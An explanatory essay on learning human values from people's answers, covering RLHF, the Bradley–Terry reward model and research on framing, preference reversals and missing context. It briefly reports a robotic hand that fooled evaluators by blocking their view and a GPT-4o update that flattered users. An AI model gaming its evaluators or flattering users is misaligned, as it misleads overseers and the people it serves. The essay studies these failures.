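# Learning human values by asking questions: the limits of preference elicitation when judgements are ambiguous

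## Teaching an AI system human values by asking questions

Preference elicitation means finding out what someone values by asking them to choose, rate or explain. It is the basis of one approach to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to reliably do what people want. Developers ask people many questions about what is better or worse, train a model to predict the answers, and then train an AI system to score well according to that model. The approach suits questions on which people have a view they can report, but on many value questions they have no such view ready. A judgement is ambiguous when the question, the criterion or the respondent's own values do not settle it. People usually answer anyway, and nothing in the training data distinguishes these answers from the others.

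### Why ask at all

The alternative to asking questions is to write the values down as rules, which is hard even where nobody disagrees. In a 2018 talk, the philosopher Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, used the example of the principle "do not harm someone needlessly". Pushing someone over in the middle of a handshake breaks this principle, but pushing them to the ground because a car is about to hit them does not. Almost anyone can judge these two cases, and thousands more, without being able to state the rule they are applying. To program the principle into a computer, someone would have to specify what counts as harm, how to recognise it and when it is justified, for every situation the system might face.

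Applying values also depends on getting facts right, so even a perfectly worded rule can be misapplied. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives the example of a rule that mentions gender. A system must recognise gender to follow the rule, but Buolamwini and Gebru found that commercial classifiers misidentified the gender of 1% of white men and up to 34% of black women.

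The plan is to collect people's judgements of cases and let a machine find the pattern, much as engineers train a self-driving car to recognise stop signs from examples. If it works, the machine ends up with the same "fuzzy access to approximate rules" that Irving and Askell say people have. Judging can also be easier than demonstrating, as Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) note in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the method's weaknesses.

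Teaching an AI system human values by asking questions could take a lot of data. Askell thought in 2018 that a need for millions to tens of millions of short interactions with people could not be ruled out. This was an extrapolation from systems such as AlphaGo Zero, which played nearly 5 million games of Go in training, rather than a measurement. Learning people's reasons might reduce the number. For example, once a system has learned roughly how much people like to eat at one meal, nobody needs to ask them whether they would prefer an omelette or 1,000 hot dogs.

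### Irving and Askell's proposal

Irving and Askell's 2019 paper was the first to set out this plan in full as a problem about the people who answer the questions. They disclaimed novelty, and the technical method was older. Casper and colleagues credit Christiano and colleagues with popularising the method in 2017, and trace it to revealed preference theory, the idea in economics that you can learn what people want from what they do.

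Irving and Askell split the task into three subproblems: satisfactorily define human values, gather data about them in a way that fits the definition, and find algorithms that learn from the data and generalise to new cases. They left the algorithms to other papers. Their working definition of values was roughly whatever causes people to choose one option over another, suitably corrected by reflection and allowing for differences between groups. Gathering data that fits this definition is hard because a quick click is only indirect evidence of someone's values. It shows what the person chose, but someone still has to argue that they would choose the same thing on reflection.

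They gave four reasons to doubt that people will answer direct questions correctly, one of which is bias. They expected direct questions to draw mostly on fast, heuristic judgement, when the target is some combination of that and slow deliberation. They cite a field experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent around 5,000 résumés in response to real job advertisements, randomly assigning white-sounding or African-American-sounding names to otherwise identical résumés. The name significantly changed the chance of a response. If each employer was in effect answering "Should we call back, given this résumé?", a model trained on the answers would learn the bias along with whatever the employers knew about hiring.

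Respondents may also lack the knowledge to answer well. Whether a particular injury amounts to medical malpractice, for example, depends on details of medicine and law that most respondents do not know. Their capacity to think is also limited. Someone could know every relevant fact and still be unable to work out the best transit system for a city, especially in a minute or two.

The remaining reason is that what counts as correct may vary between communities. In a trust game, an investor hands money to a trustee, who decides how much to give back. Returning at least half may be correct in one community but not in another. Irving and Askell thought a researcher could find out the local norm by asking earlier players how much the trustee *should* return, but not by asking how much most trustees *do* return, which measures something different.

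In all these cases a person misses a right answer that Irving and Askell believed exists. They suggested defining it as the answer the person would give with all the world's knowledge, unlimited time and help in avoiding biases, a state they identified with what philosophers call reflective equilibrium. They hoped that debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, might approximate this state. They also expected some disagreements to remain after any amount of reflection, and suggested inaction as a usually safe fallback for those. That possibility deserves more than the two paragraphs they gave it, because there may be no right answer for a person to report.

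### From a question to a score

In practice, teaching an AI system human values by asking questions is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a friend has written a dull novel and wants to know what the user thought of it. The developer samples two replies. Reply A advises the user to be kind and admit that the book dragged, and reply B advises the user to claim to have loved it. Showing someone both replies and asking which is better is called a pairwise comparison.

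By this point the developer has decided whom to ask and what to tell them. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI had reported that roughly half of its evaluators were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, and that as of 2023 no public research had examined how the framing of the instructions affects the answers.

The respondent then clicks on A or B. As Casper and colleagues describe it, the usual formal model assumes that the respondent's desires fit a single reward function, a fixed scale of how good each possible reply is. The click depends on that function, the replies shown and some random noise. Casper and colleagues add that this model fails to reflect reality in several ways.

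Next the developer trains a reward model, which gives each reply a score. Respondents never supply scores, only winners, so the developer needs a formula that connects the two. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model. Google, for instance, used it for the reward function described in *Gemma* (2024), the technical report on its open models of that name. Write *a* for the score of reply A and *b* for the score of reply B. Then:

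P(A chosen over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the scores, and it is 50% when the scores are equal. If 75 out of 100 respondents choose A, the odds are 3 to 1. The formula makes the odds equal to exp(a − b), so a − b = ln 3, or about 1.1. Training adjusts the scores over many comparisons at once until the predicted probabilities fit the clicks as well as possible.

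The formula also predicts how people would choose between replies that nobody has compared. If 75% choose A over B, and 75% choose B over a third reply, C, the two score gaps add up to ln 9, about 2.2, and the formula predicts that 90% will choose A over C. This is an empirical claim about how people behave. It assumes that every option has one stable score, and that on each occasion the respondent perceives each score plus a random error and picks the option that comes out higher. If the errors are independent and follow the same Gumbel distribution, these assumptions give exactly the Bradley–Terry formula.

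Very different groups of people can produce the same fitted gap. Seventy-five clicks for A out of 100 could come from 100 people who all lean towards A but waver, from 75 people who would always choose A and 25 who would always choose B, or from 50 people who would always choose A and 50 who have no idea and choose at random. The fitted gap is 1.1 in each case, but the formula assumes the first.

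The gap also doesn't measure how much a choice matters. One of Askell's sample questions is whether it is better to save someone 20 minutes or 10. If 99 in 100 people say 20, the gap is ln 99, about 4.6. If people split 60 to 40 over a life-and-death decision, the gap is about 0.4. Reading the scores as amounts of value would imply that the ten minutes mattered more than ten times as much as the life-and-death decision.

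Finally, the developer trains the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original chatbot. Small errors in the scores then become errors in the chatbot's behaviour. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand that was trained to grasp an object. The evaluators saw only two-dimensional images, and the hand learned to move into their line of sight to the object, because this looked the same in the images as reaching for it.

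### Four sources of ambiguity

Those evaluators knew what they wanted to see, but someone facing an ambiguous judgement may not, and there are four possible reasons why.

A question may leave out information that respondents need to answer it. Askell's simple example is the question of whether it is better to give a particular family medicine or books. The answer is medicine if someone in the family is seriously ill, but probably books if everyone is well and the children have nothing to read. Respondents who do not know the family's situation have to guess, and two respondents with identical values will disagree if they guess differently.

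A question can give raters all the facts and still use a vague criterion. One example in the Model Spec, OpenAI's document describing how its models should behave, is a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the right reply is a structured plan, and that a reply that insists on ethical questions first is a violation. Raters asked which of the two replies is more "helpful and safe" could still disagree. One might take "safe" to mean safe for the user, who is in no danger, while another might think of the future smokers. OpenAI itself calls the meaning of the phrase "extremely context-dependent".

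Some respondents have no settled view. Suppose a researcher asks whether an AI system that manages a nature reserve should spend its last funds on a rare moss or a rare beetle, supplies every fact about both, and makes it clear that the question is which one the respondent would rather keep. Most people have never had an opinion about this and will form one on the spot, perhaps choosing the beetle because they liked beetles as a child.

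Sometimes the values themselves conflict. Honesty and kindness still conflict for the user with the dull novel even if that user knows everything relevant, understands "better" exactly as the developer meant it, and firmly values both. OpenAI recognises this conflict, between the principles titled "Do not lie" and "Be warm", and resolves it by asking for politeness without white lies. That is a decision about which value takes priority, and a respondent who ranked them the other way round would not have made a factual mistake.

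Any of these can push the split towards 50–50 and the score gap towards zero, as two equally good replies would. They need different remedies. An extra sentence about the family's health would settle the medicine question, and a definition of "safe" would help with the tobacco company, but neither kind of fix would help much with the beetle. Real questions also tend to mix the sources. The novel, for example, gets easier to judge if the friend is about to quit a job to write full time.

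### Human answers beside written principles and AI graders

By 2025, the leading laboratories used human comparisons as one input among several. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes scoring each response on correctness, helpfulness, adherence to the Model Spec, safety and whether users like it. The relative weights of these reward signals shape the model's behaviour.

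A failed update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, prompted that account. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025, with an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and three days later the company began to withdraw it. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including the new signal, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding such behaviour in check. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. Some expert testers had felt before launch that the model was slightly off, but the small group of users in the trials liked it, and the company sided with the users. Arguably, the users were judging whether they liked the model's replies, while the testers were judging whether it should behave that way.

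OpenAI's statement *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) explains that the company had intended the Model Spec to provide the principles and user clicks to help teach the model how to apply them. People's answers can also change the principles themselves. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide, found that they largely agreed with the Spec, and adopted changes based on the disagreements.

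Anthropic's written principles take the form of a constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), whose lead authors include Askell from the 2019 paper, describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models. Anthropic treats it as the final authority on how Claude should behave. Claude uses the text to generate training data, including rankings of possible responses, which people originally produced in RLHF. Anthropic still uses human comparisons as well. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers, though that passage gives no figure for how much of it they do.

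AI graders often work from a rubric, a list of criteria for judging replies to a given prompt. AI feedback took on a larger role in training in late 2024 and into 2025, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), and rubrics extended reinforcement learning to prompts without a clearly checkable answer. In the experiments of *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), on medicine and science, a fixed list of generic criteria did worse than criteria written for each prompt. People still matter indirectly. In the same experiments, AI-written rubrics agreed better with human preferences when the AI worked from reference answers, which stood in for expert supervision.

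A grader's scores on the separate criteria still have to be combined into one reward. The usual method is to multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the formula. Someone has to choose the weights, and that choice can change which reply gets the higher reward even when every score is right. Suppose the honest reply about the novel scores 1 for honesty and 0.4 for warmth, and the flattering reply scores 0.3 and 1. With weights of 0.6 on honesty and 0.4 on warmth, the honest reply wins by 0.76 to 0.58. If the weights are swapped, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.64.

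## How people answer when they have no settled preference

Someone who has to choose between the rare moss and the rare beetle will usually pick one, and a reward model is trained on that choice like any other. Psychologists have argued for decades about what such an answer measures. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) illustrates the main positions with three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them.

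On one view, people have values in the way they have a body temperature, and they report them with some error. The Bradley–Terry model fits this view, since it gives every option a stable score that the respondent perceives with random noise. On a second view, people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. On a third, people often have no value to report until someone asks, and they then form a constructed preference from whatever the question brings to mind.

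If people answer by reporting a preference they already hold, two ways of asking for it should get the same answer. Slovic divides this requirement into two conditions. Description invariance means that the preference stays the same when the researcher rewords the options. Procedure invariance means that it stays the same when the researcher changes the method of asking, for example from choosing between two options to naming a price for each. Weight satisfies procedure invariance, because the heavier of two stones is the same whether you compare them on a balance or weigh them one at a time. An imprecise scale will sometimes rank two similar stones wrongly, but it should err about equally often in each direction.

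### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested procedure invariance with pairs of bets like this one:

| Bet | Win | Lose | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | $3.94 |

In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet, one bet at a time, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Someone who prefers the safer bet should want more money for it. But 127 of the students (73%) put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet. The reverse mistake, choosing the long shot but putting a higher price on the safer bet,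 was rare, and 83% of the students never made it. Indifference doesn't explain the reversals, because the students rated the strength of their preferences at 2.94 on average, on a scale from 1 to 4, and the ratings were just as high for the pairs where their choices and prices conflicted.

The students were paid for taking part but never played the bets, so they may have been careless. Lichtenstein and Slovic therefore ran another experiment with 14 students who played the bets for real. Each student went through the choices and the prices three times, and on the last round the experimenter read out the earlier answers and invited the student to reconsider. Reversals became somewhat less common, but when students chose the safer bet they still priced the long shot higher 56% of the time, against 11% for the opposite reversal.

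Lichtenstein and Slovic then took the experiment to the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, where a professional dealer ran the game and people played with their own money. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972), they report that 44 players, seven of them dealers, finished at least one game. The players chose the safer of two favourable bets 229 times, and in 185 of those cases (81%) they put a higher price on the riskier one. The stakes were low, since most players set their chips at five cents, but they had volunteered for a game that took between one and four hours.

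Economists had good reason to hope the result was a mistake, because their theories assume that people have consistent preferences and choose what they most prefer. Slovic recounts how Grether and Plott set out in 1979 to discredit the psychologists' work "as applied to economics". They listed thirteen criticisms and possible flaws, including that people might behave oddly because psychologists were running the experiment. The reversals persisted even after they changed the incentives, let participants say they were indifferent, and had economists run the sessions.

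### Why the method changes the answer

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the amounts of money in the bet, because a price is itself an amount of money. Someone pricing the long shot starts at the $16 prize and adjusts downwards for the poor odds, usually not far enough. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point and gives more weight to the chance of winning.

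Bets that lose money on average provided a good test of this explanation. When the striking number is a large possible loss, someone who starts there and adjusts too little will value the bet too low, so the reversals should run the other way. This happened in the casino, where players who chose the bet with the large possible loss later put a higher value on the other bet 76% of the time. The result also counts against the idea that players asked high prices for whatever was exciting to play.

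If answering in money draws people's attention to the money in the question, using non-cash prizes should weaken the effect. Slovic describes an experiment that replaced some of the cash prizes with prizes such as a dinner for two or a week's pass to every cinema in town. Reversals fell from 41% to 24% but didn't disappear, so the explanation seems right but incomplete.

Someone who holds the first umpire's view can reply that people do have a stable preference and that pricing is a biased way to measure it. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found in 1990 that nearly two-thirds of reversals came from people pricing the long shot above an amount of cash that they chose over the bet. But Slovic points out that calling this "overpricing" does not make the choice the true preference. A third thermometer can settle a disagreement between two others, but here every further measurement is another question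 that influences the answer in its own way.

The problem also occurs outside gambling. In one experiment that Slovic reviews, people compared two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% preferred the programme that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Judging by their answers, only 4% would choose the programme that saved more lives. Slovic and colleagues think that people need a reason for a choice, and saving more lives is an easy one to give. Filling in the number requires deciding how much money saving a life is worth, which is harder to think about and makes the cost harder to ignore.

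Similarly, when people compared cleaner air with a better computer, 41% chose the air as the more valuable improvement but put a higher cash value on the computer. A developer who relies on pairwise comparisons is using the method that favours the nobler-sounding reason. Raters who had to choose between the two replies about the dull novel might pick the honest one partly because honesty is easy to defend. They might show more sympathy for the kind one if they had to say how much honesty they would give up for how much kindness. Asking only which reply is better is therefore not a neutral starting point, though the resulting choices aren't necessarily wrong.

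Some apparent preference reversals come from the scale of options the researcher offers. In *Preference Reversals During Risk Elicitation*, Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2020) asked 240 people to choose between gambles and sure amounts of money. One gamble was a 1% chance of winning £400, worth £4 on average. When the chance of winning was small, people mostly appeared risk-seeking if the sure amounts rose steeply from £1 to £400, but risk-averse if the amounts were evenly spaced around £4. Kusev and colleagues conclude that people construct their risk preferences during the task.

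That may be so, but the scoring method could produce some of the reversal by itself. Suppose someone consistently values the gamble at £3. On the steep list, they reject £2.70 and accept £7.30, so their value is scored as the midpoint, £5, which counts as risk-seeking. On the even list, they reject £2.80 and accept £4, so their value is scored as £3.40, which counts as risk-averse. The casino results do not depend on midpoints, so this objection is a weaker defence there of theories that assume people know what they want.

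### One outbreak in two wordings

The wording of a question can affect answers as much as the method used to ask it. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine a disease that is expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group of 155 read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

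This is a framing effect, a change of answer caused by wording alone. Tversky and Kahneman explain it by the starting point people use. People who read "saved" tend to start from 600 deaths and count gains, and people tend to be cautious with gains. Those who read "die" tend to start from no deaths and count losses, and people tend to take risks to avoid a loss. Different people answered the two versions, so the experiment can't show which individuals would have switched. But if the two groups were alike, a difference of 50 percentage points means that at least half of the people would have switched.

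A reward model trained on answers to the first wording would score the certain option about 0.9 higher than the other, since ln(72/28) ≈ 0.9. Trained on answers to the second, it would score the certain option about 1.3 lower, since ln(22/78) ≈ −1.3. If a developer used each wording half the time without recording which, 47% of answers would favour the certain option, a gap of about −0.1. The model would then score the two programmes almost equally, although a clear majority of respondents preferred one of them under each wording.

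The two versions may not be quite equivalent. "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be, which would make the certain option better than it appears. The instructions told respondents to treat the estimates as exact, which makes this reading less natural, but respondents could still adopt it. The result has held up well. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians, and when the Many Labs project repeated the problem in dozens of samples in 2014, the shift appeared again at roughly half its original size.

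### Answers from people with no opinion

Political scientists met the same difficulty when they asked a panel of Americans the same questions about government policy in 1956, 1958 and 1960. The political scientist Philip Converse found correlations of only 0.3 to 0.5 between answers two years apart, according to *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of the debate that followed. A correlation of 1 would mean that people's relative positions had not changed, and 0 would mean that their first answers did not help predict their second.

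Converse argued that people had not simply changed their minds, because the correlations between their answers were typically as high over four years as over two. If 30% of people really switched sides every two years, 70% would be on their original side after two years but only 58% after four (0.7 × 0.7 for those who never switched, plus 0.3 × 0.3 for those who switched back). If instead 40% had a firm opinion and the other 60% tossed a coin at each interview, 70% would match their first answer after two years and also after four.

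Converse concluded that the second picture was close to the truth. It fitted the answers to one question, about the government's role in electric power and housing, almost perfectly, and the answers to the other questions less well. On this view, many answers were non-attitudes, given by people who had no opinion but wanted to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant.

Others blamed the questions, including Christopher Achen, who argued in 1975 that people's attitudes are stable and that vague wording makes them hard to measure. Zaller and Feldman (1987), in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, describe this as a dispute between "vague minds" and "vague questions", and think both sides overlooked that many people who waver have several conflicting opinions about the matter.

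Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, proposed a model of how people answer survey questions. They call any reason for favouring one side of an issue a consideration, and assume that most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues. When an interviewer asks a question, only some of these come to mind, and those the respondent has thought about recently are more likely to do so. The respondent averages the considerations that come to mind and answers accordingly.

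One respondent, a teacher, strongly favoured more government spending in May because schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted spending cut because the government was too big, and did not mention schools. The teacher may not have felt any conflict either time. If so, both answers were sincere, but neither was a settled opinion about government spending.

Suppose, in this model, that 70% of the considerations in a person's head favour cuts. If only one comes to mind at random, the person will favour cuts 70% of the time and give the same answer in two interviews 58% of the time. If three come to mind and the majority decides, these figures rise to 78% and 66%. Thinking longer therefore makes answers steadier, even with the same underlying considerations. Zaller and Feldman report that, on typical questions asked six months apart, only 45–55% of people gave the same answer, compared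 with about 30% expected by chance.

So far this is compatible with the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person's answers also vary. The model has difficulty when the questionnaire affects what comes to mind. In one Cold War survey, half the sample was asked whether communist reporters should be allowed to work in the United States, and 37% said yes. The other half was first asked whether American reporters should be allowed in Russia, which most of them favoured, and 73% then said yes to the communist reporters. The earlier question presumably made people think about fairness. A reward model has no single probability to learn in this case, because the probability of a yes depends on what was asked before.

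Zaller and Feldman also tried to observe the considerations directly. In two interviews a month apart in 1987, some respondents talked about the issues before answering, and about three-quarters of them showed signs of conflict. Others answered first and then described what had gone through their minds, and those descriptions correlated with their answers at about 0.7. This correlation gives the model some support, but people may describe thoughts that fit the answer they have just given. Zaller and Feldman accept that the correlations do not establish what caused what.

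People sometimes answer questions about things they cannot have considered. Smith describes surveys in which 26–31% of a national sample gave opinions on two extremely obscure pieces of legislation, and 33% of a sample from the Cincinnati area took sides on a law that did not exist. These answers were often guesses with some reasoning behind them. Many people apparently supported one of the obscure laws, the Monetary Control Act, because they wanted to control inflation and thought the act would do so. It actually dealt with bank regulation. Such an answer is some evidence about the respondent's attitude to inflation, but a model would record it as support for the act.

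### Offering "don't know"

The obvious remedy is to let people say that they have no opinion. According to Smith, an explicit "don't know" option typically raises the share of people who say they don't know by 20 to 25 percentage points. In a 1978 experiment that asked people how conservative or liberal they thought they were, the share rose from 4.7% to 22.4%. A pairwise comparison without such an option would record all of these people as preferring A or B.

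Not everyone who chooses "don't know" lacks an opinion. In the election surveys that Smith reviews, between a third and a half of those who took no side were torn between the sides. Others may be shy or want to finish the interview. In *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*, Krosnick and colleagues (2002) examined nine experiments to test whether the option gives respondents an excuse to avoid the effort of reporting opinions they do have. They found that it appealed most to people with the least education.

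That worry became conventional wisdom among survey researchers, as *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (2024) recounts before arguing that it should be reconsidered. I don't expect one rule to suit every question. "Don't know" is a good answer from someone who has never heard of the Monetary Control Act and is asked about it, but it poorly describes the views of someone who has worried for years about honesty and kindness. If the developer drops both kinds of "don't know" from the data, the reward model will learn mostly from people who find the question easy.

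### How far experience helps

None of this shows that people construct every preference from nothing. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, suggest that people construct preferences when a choice is new to them and develop stable ones with practice. For example, a first-time parent buying a pushchair may not know whether a heavy one is better because it is sturdy or worse because it is hard to steer, but will know after pushing one around for two years.

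To test this, Hoeffler and Ariely used unpleasant noises, which nobody had experience of choosing between. In their first study, 84 students were presented with noises that differed in loudness, length and the number of points they earned, which counted towards the students' pay. Some students only read descriptions of the noises, and others heard them too. Two more groups chose between noises and then heard the one they had picked. One of these groups had easy choices, because the two noises were equally loud and long but one earned more points. The other faced real trade-offs, such as more points for a louder noise. Everyone then made the same 45 comparisons between new noises. Preferences became stable fastest among students who had faced the trade-offs. Two further studies found that making a choice, and making choices repeatedly, also helped preferences stabilise.

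Slovic cites two experiments from the 1990s that eliminated even preference reversals in markets where people traded repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. Answers also seem steadier on familiar subjects. Smith's review reports that answers are more stable over time when questions are concrete and close to everyday life, and when people find the issue important. Zaller later acknowledged that a fuller version of the sampling model overlooks some attitudes that are harder to shape.

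Familiarity with a subject is a less reliable protection against the effects of wording. Smith reports that, more often than not, wording and context affect less educated or less politically involved people no more than others, although when there is a difference, these groups are usually affected more. The physicians who reversed their choices on the disease problem were presumably familiar with disease. Even professional philosophers judge moral cases differently depending on the order in which they read them.

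People have had much more practice with some moral questions than with others. Most adults have told a friend a white lie, or declined to, and seen how the friend reacted. Their judgement about the dull novel draws on years of such experience. Almost nobody has decided which species an AI system should save, and people asked more than once which patient should get a kidney sometimes change their answer. It seems reasonable to expect constructed preferences to be more common on these less familiar questions, though the experiments with noises and bets do not test this.

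Developers could give respondents some of the practice they lack. Someone might compare the moss and the beetle in twenty versions of the question, with different numbers of each and different chances of survival, and discover which differences matter to them. However, developers can't easily let respondents experience the outcome of their choices. Hoeffler and Ariely's students heard the noise they had chosen, and the traders lost money when they were inconsistent, but a respondent who chooses the beetle won't have a similar experience to show them whether the moss was the better choice.

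Practice can also make an answer stable without making it a good report of what the person cares about. A trader whose price and choice conflict can become consistent by changing either one, since only the conflict loses them money. A rater who decides on the third question that animals come before plants, and applies that rule to the next five hundred questions, will seem to have a firm conviction. Irving and Askell wanted the answers people would give after reflection, but this rater may have stopped reflecting once they had a rule.

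## When a question omits the context the answer depends on

Even someone with firm values can't answer a question well if it leaves out a fact that matters to them. Askell's question about whether to give medicine or books to a family leaves out such a fact. A developer can't add every detail, and some details ought to make no difference, so someone has to decide which ones matter.

### Which details should change an answer

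Some details should affect the answer. Cheng (2026) points out in the position paper *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* that the better of two replies depends on who is asking, why, what they already know and what they will do with the answer. In a moral dilemma, it also matters who would be harmed and what else the person deciding could do. Killing a kidnapper to free hostages is harder to defend if the police are about to free them anyway.

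Other details clearly shouldn't matter, such as which option comes first or whether the options are labelled A and B. Researchers can average these out. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) put moral dilemmas to 22 language models. They asked about each dilemma in three question formats, with the options in both orders, repeated each combination ten times, and averaged the 60 answers. Then they changed details they considered morally relevant.

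Family ties are harder to classify. Sauter and Schirmer observe that a law-abiding citizen who would not smuggle illegal medicine for a stranger might do it for their own child. The drug is just as illegal and the illness just as severe in both cases. On one view, the family tie is a good reason to act differently, because parents have duties to their children that they don't have to strangers. On another, the stranger's life matters just as much, and favouring family is a bias, like the employers' preference for white-sounding names. People on both sides agree that family ties influence these choices, so measuring how strong the influence is won't settle whether it is justified.

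The answer may also depend on the AI system's job. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that a legal AI system might need to ignore family ties, while a personal assistant might need to respond to them. They wrote an instruction for each case, one telling a model to treat everyone as having equal standing, whatever their family ties, and the other telling it that our obligations are often deeper towards those close to us. A developer makes a value judgement by picking either instruction, and also by deciding whether to mention family in a question. Sauter and Schirmer warn against treating human partiality as the ideal.

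### How far added details move people

To compare the models with people, Sauter and Schirmer surveyed 132 participants on 20 dilemmas, each pitting a moral rule against some benefit of breaking it. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. A "consequentialist" version added that killing him could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. An "emotional" version added a recording of the hostages' terrified screams. In a "relational" version, the hostages were "your family". Each participant saw only one version of each dilemma.

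| Version | Share choosing to break the rule | Average shift | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57% | – | – |
| Consequentialist | 65% | 0.083 | 0.04 to 0.13 |
| Emotional | 67% | 0.105 | 0.04 to 0.18 |
| Relational | 69% | 0.122 | 0.05 to 0.19 |

The survey is good evidence that each kind of detail makes people more willing to break a rule, on average, in dilemmas like these. It doesn't establish that family ties have the largest effect, because the intervals overlap heavily. It is also weak evidence about any single dilemma. If the versions were evenly distributed, about 33 people saw each one, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of 20 percentage points between two versions.

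The participants were unpaid volunteers, 86% of them from a European cultural background and 71% under 35. They were told to go with their gut feeling, so their answers may differ from those they would give on reflection. Sauter and Schirmer chose ambiguous dilemmas and wrote every added detail to favour breaking the rule, so the results don't show that context generally makes people more lenient. Learning that the gang leader was acting under threat would presumably have made participants less lenient.

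Part of the consequentialist shift may be a sensible response to new information. The original dilemma doesn't mention further crimes, and preventing them is an extra reason to kill the leader. The screams add less new information, since anyone would expect hostages to be terrified.

Cheng proposes to avoid the problem of context by asking people what is wrong with a reply instead of which reply is better. Cheng considers prohibitions stable because a factual error does not become correct in a different context. That seems right for Cheng's example, the claim that Paris is the capital of Germany. But "Do not kill" and "Do not break the law" are also prohibitions, and Sauter and Schirmer's participants were often willing to break such rules, and more willing when they learned more about the situation.

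### Fifty versions of the same act

In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) varied the circumstances of the same act much more widely. They wrote 50 short scenarios for each of six acts: euthanasia, killing to protect, lying to support someone, lying out of self-interest, stealing and illegal protest. The 101 participants, mostly French and Spanish, each responded to 50 of the 300 scenarios with blame, support or neither, so about 17 people judged each scenario.

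In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night. About 59% of respondents supported the farmer, 18% blamed him and 24% were neutral. Those who blamed him may have pictured a lost hiker while those who supported him pictured an armed robber. Or they may all have pictured the same stranger and disagreed about how far someone may go to defend a barn. Their answers don't show which explanation is right. Morlat and colleagues also used a language model to list the features of each scenario, and the list for this one included "armed attacker", although the scenario mentions no weapon except the farmer's.

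Morlat and colleagues then grouped the scenarios for each act by how people's answers split. They found four to six groups per act, which they call moral contexts. One group included both a father who steals food for his starving children and a soldier who takes rations from enemy camps to feed his platoon. For euthanasia, explicit consent was associated with a group of scenarios that people mostly supported.

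The exact number of groups isn't reliable. Morlat and colleagues tuned their grouping method on simulated samples of 1,000 answers each, but their actual data had only 17 answers per scenario, so chance could make similar scenarios look different. When they applied a standard clustering method to the same data, it found only two to four groups per act. Still, people clearly judged some cases of stealing very differently from others, so asking only whether stealing is wrong would mix these judgements together.

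Information about the circumstances also helped to predict people's judgements. Using the groups and the listed features, Morlat and colleagues predicted the most common answer for about 60% of scenarios, compared with about 30% when they only asked language models to judge. The improvement was smaller for the largest of their three models, which got about 45% right without the groups and features.

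### When respondents imagine different people asking

Missing context also causes disagreement when people compare chatbot replies. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 annotator disagreements from each of two datasets. One common cause was a prompt that left something out, so that each reply suited a different reasonable reading. The public version of one of these datasets, HelpSteer2, excludes examples with high disagreement. This makes the data more consistent but also removes many of the questions where missing context matters most.

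Developers could ask respondents not to infer details that a scenario does not state, as Sauter and Schirmer did. But it is hard to judge a reply to a stranger without some idea of who the stranger is.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. Respondents compare a full answer, which gives the doses, with a refusal that offers a helpline number. Of these, 60% imagine a nurse asking and mildly favour the full answer, while 40% imagine a distressed teenager and strongly oppose it. They may all have the same values, and would agree completely if they knew who was asking.

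The reward model's training data shows only that 60% chose the full answer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the full answer therefore scores ln(60/40) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41, higher than the other answer, whoever sends the message. Everyone would have said that their choice depends on the user, but the score omits that condition.

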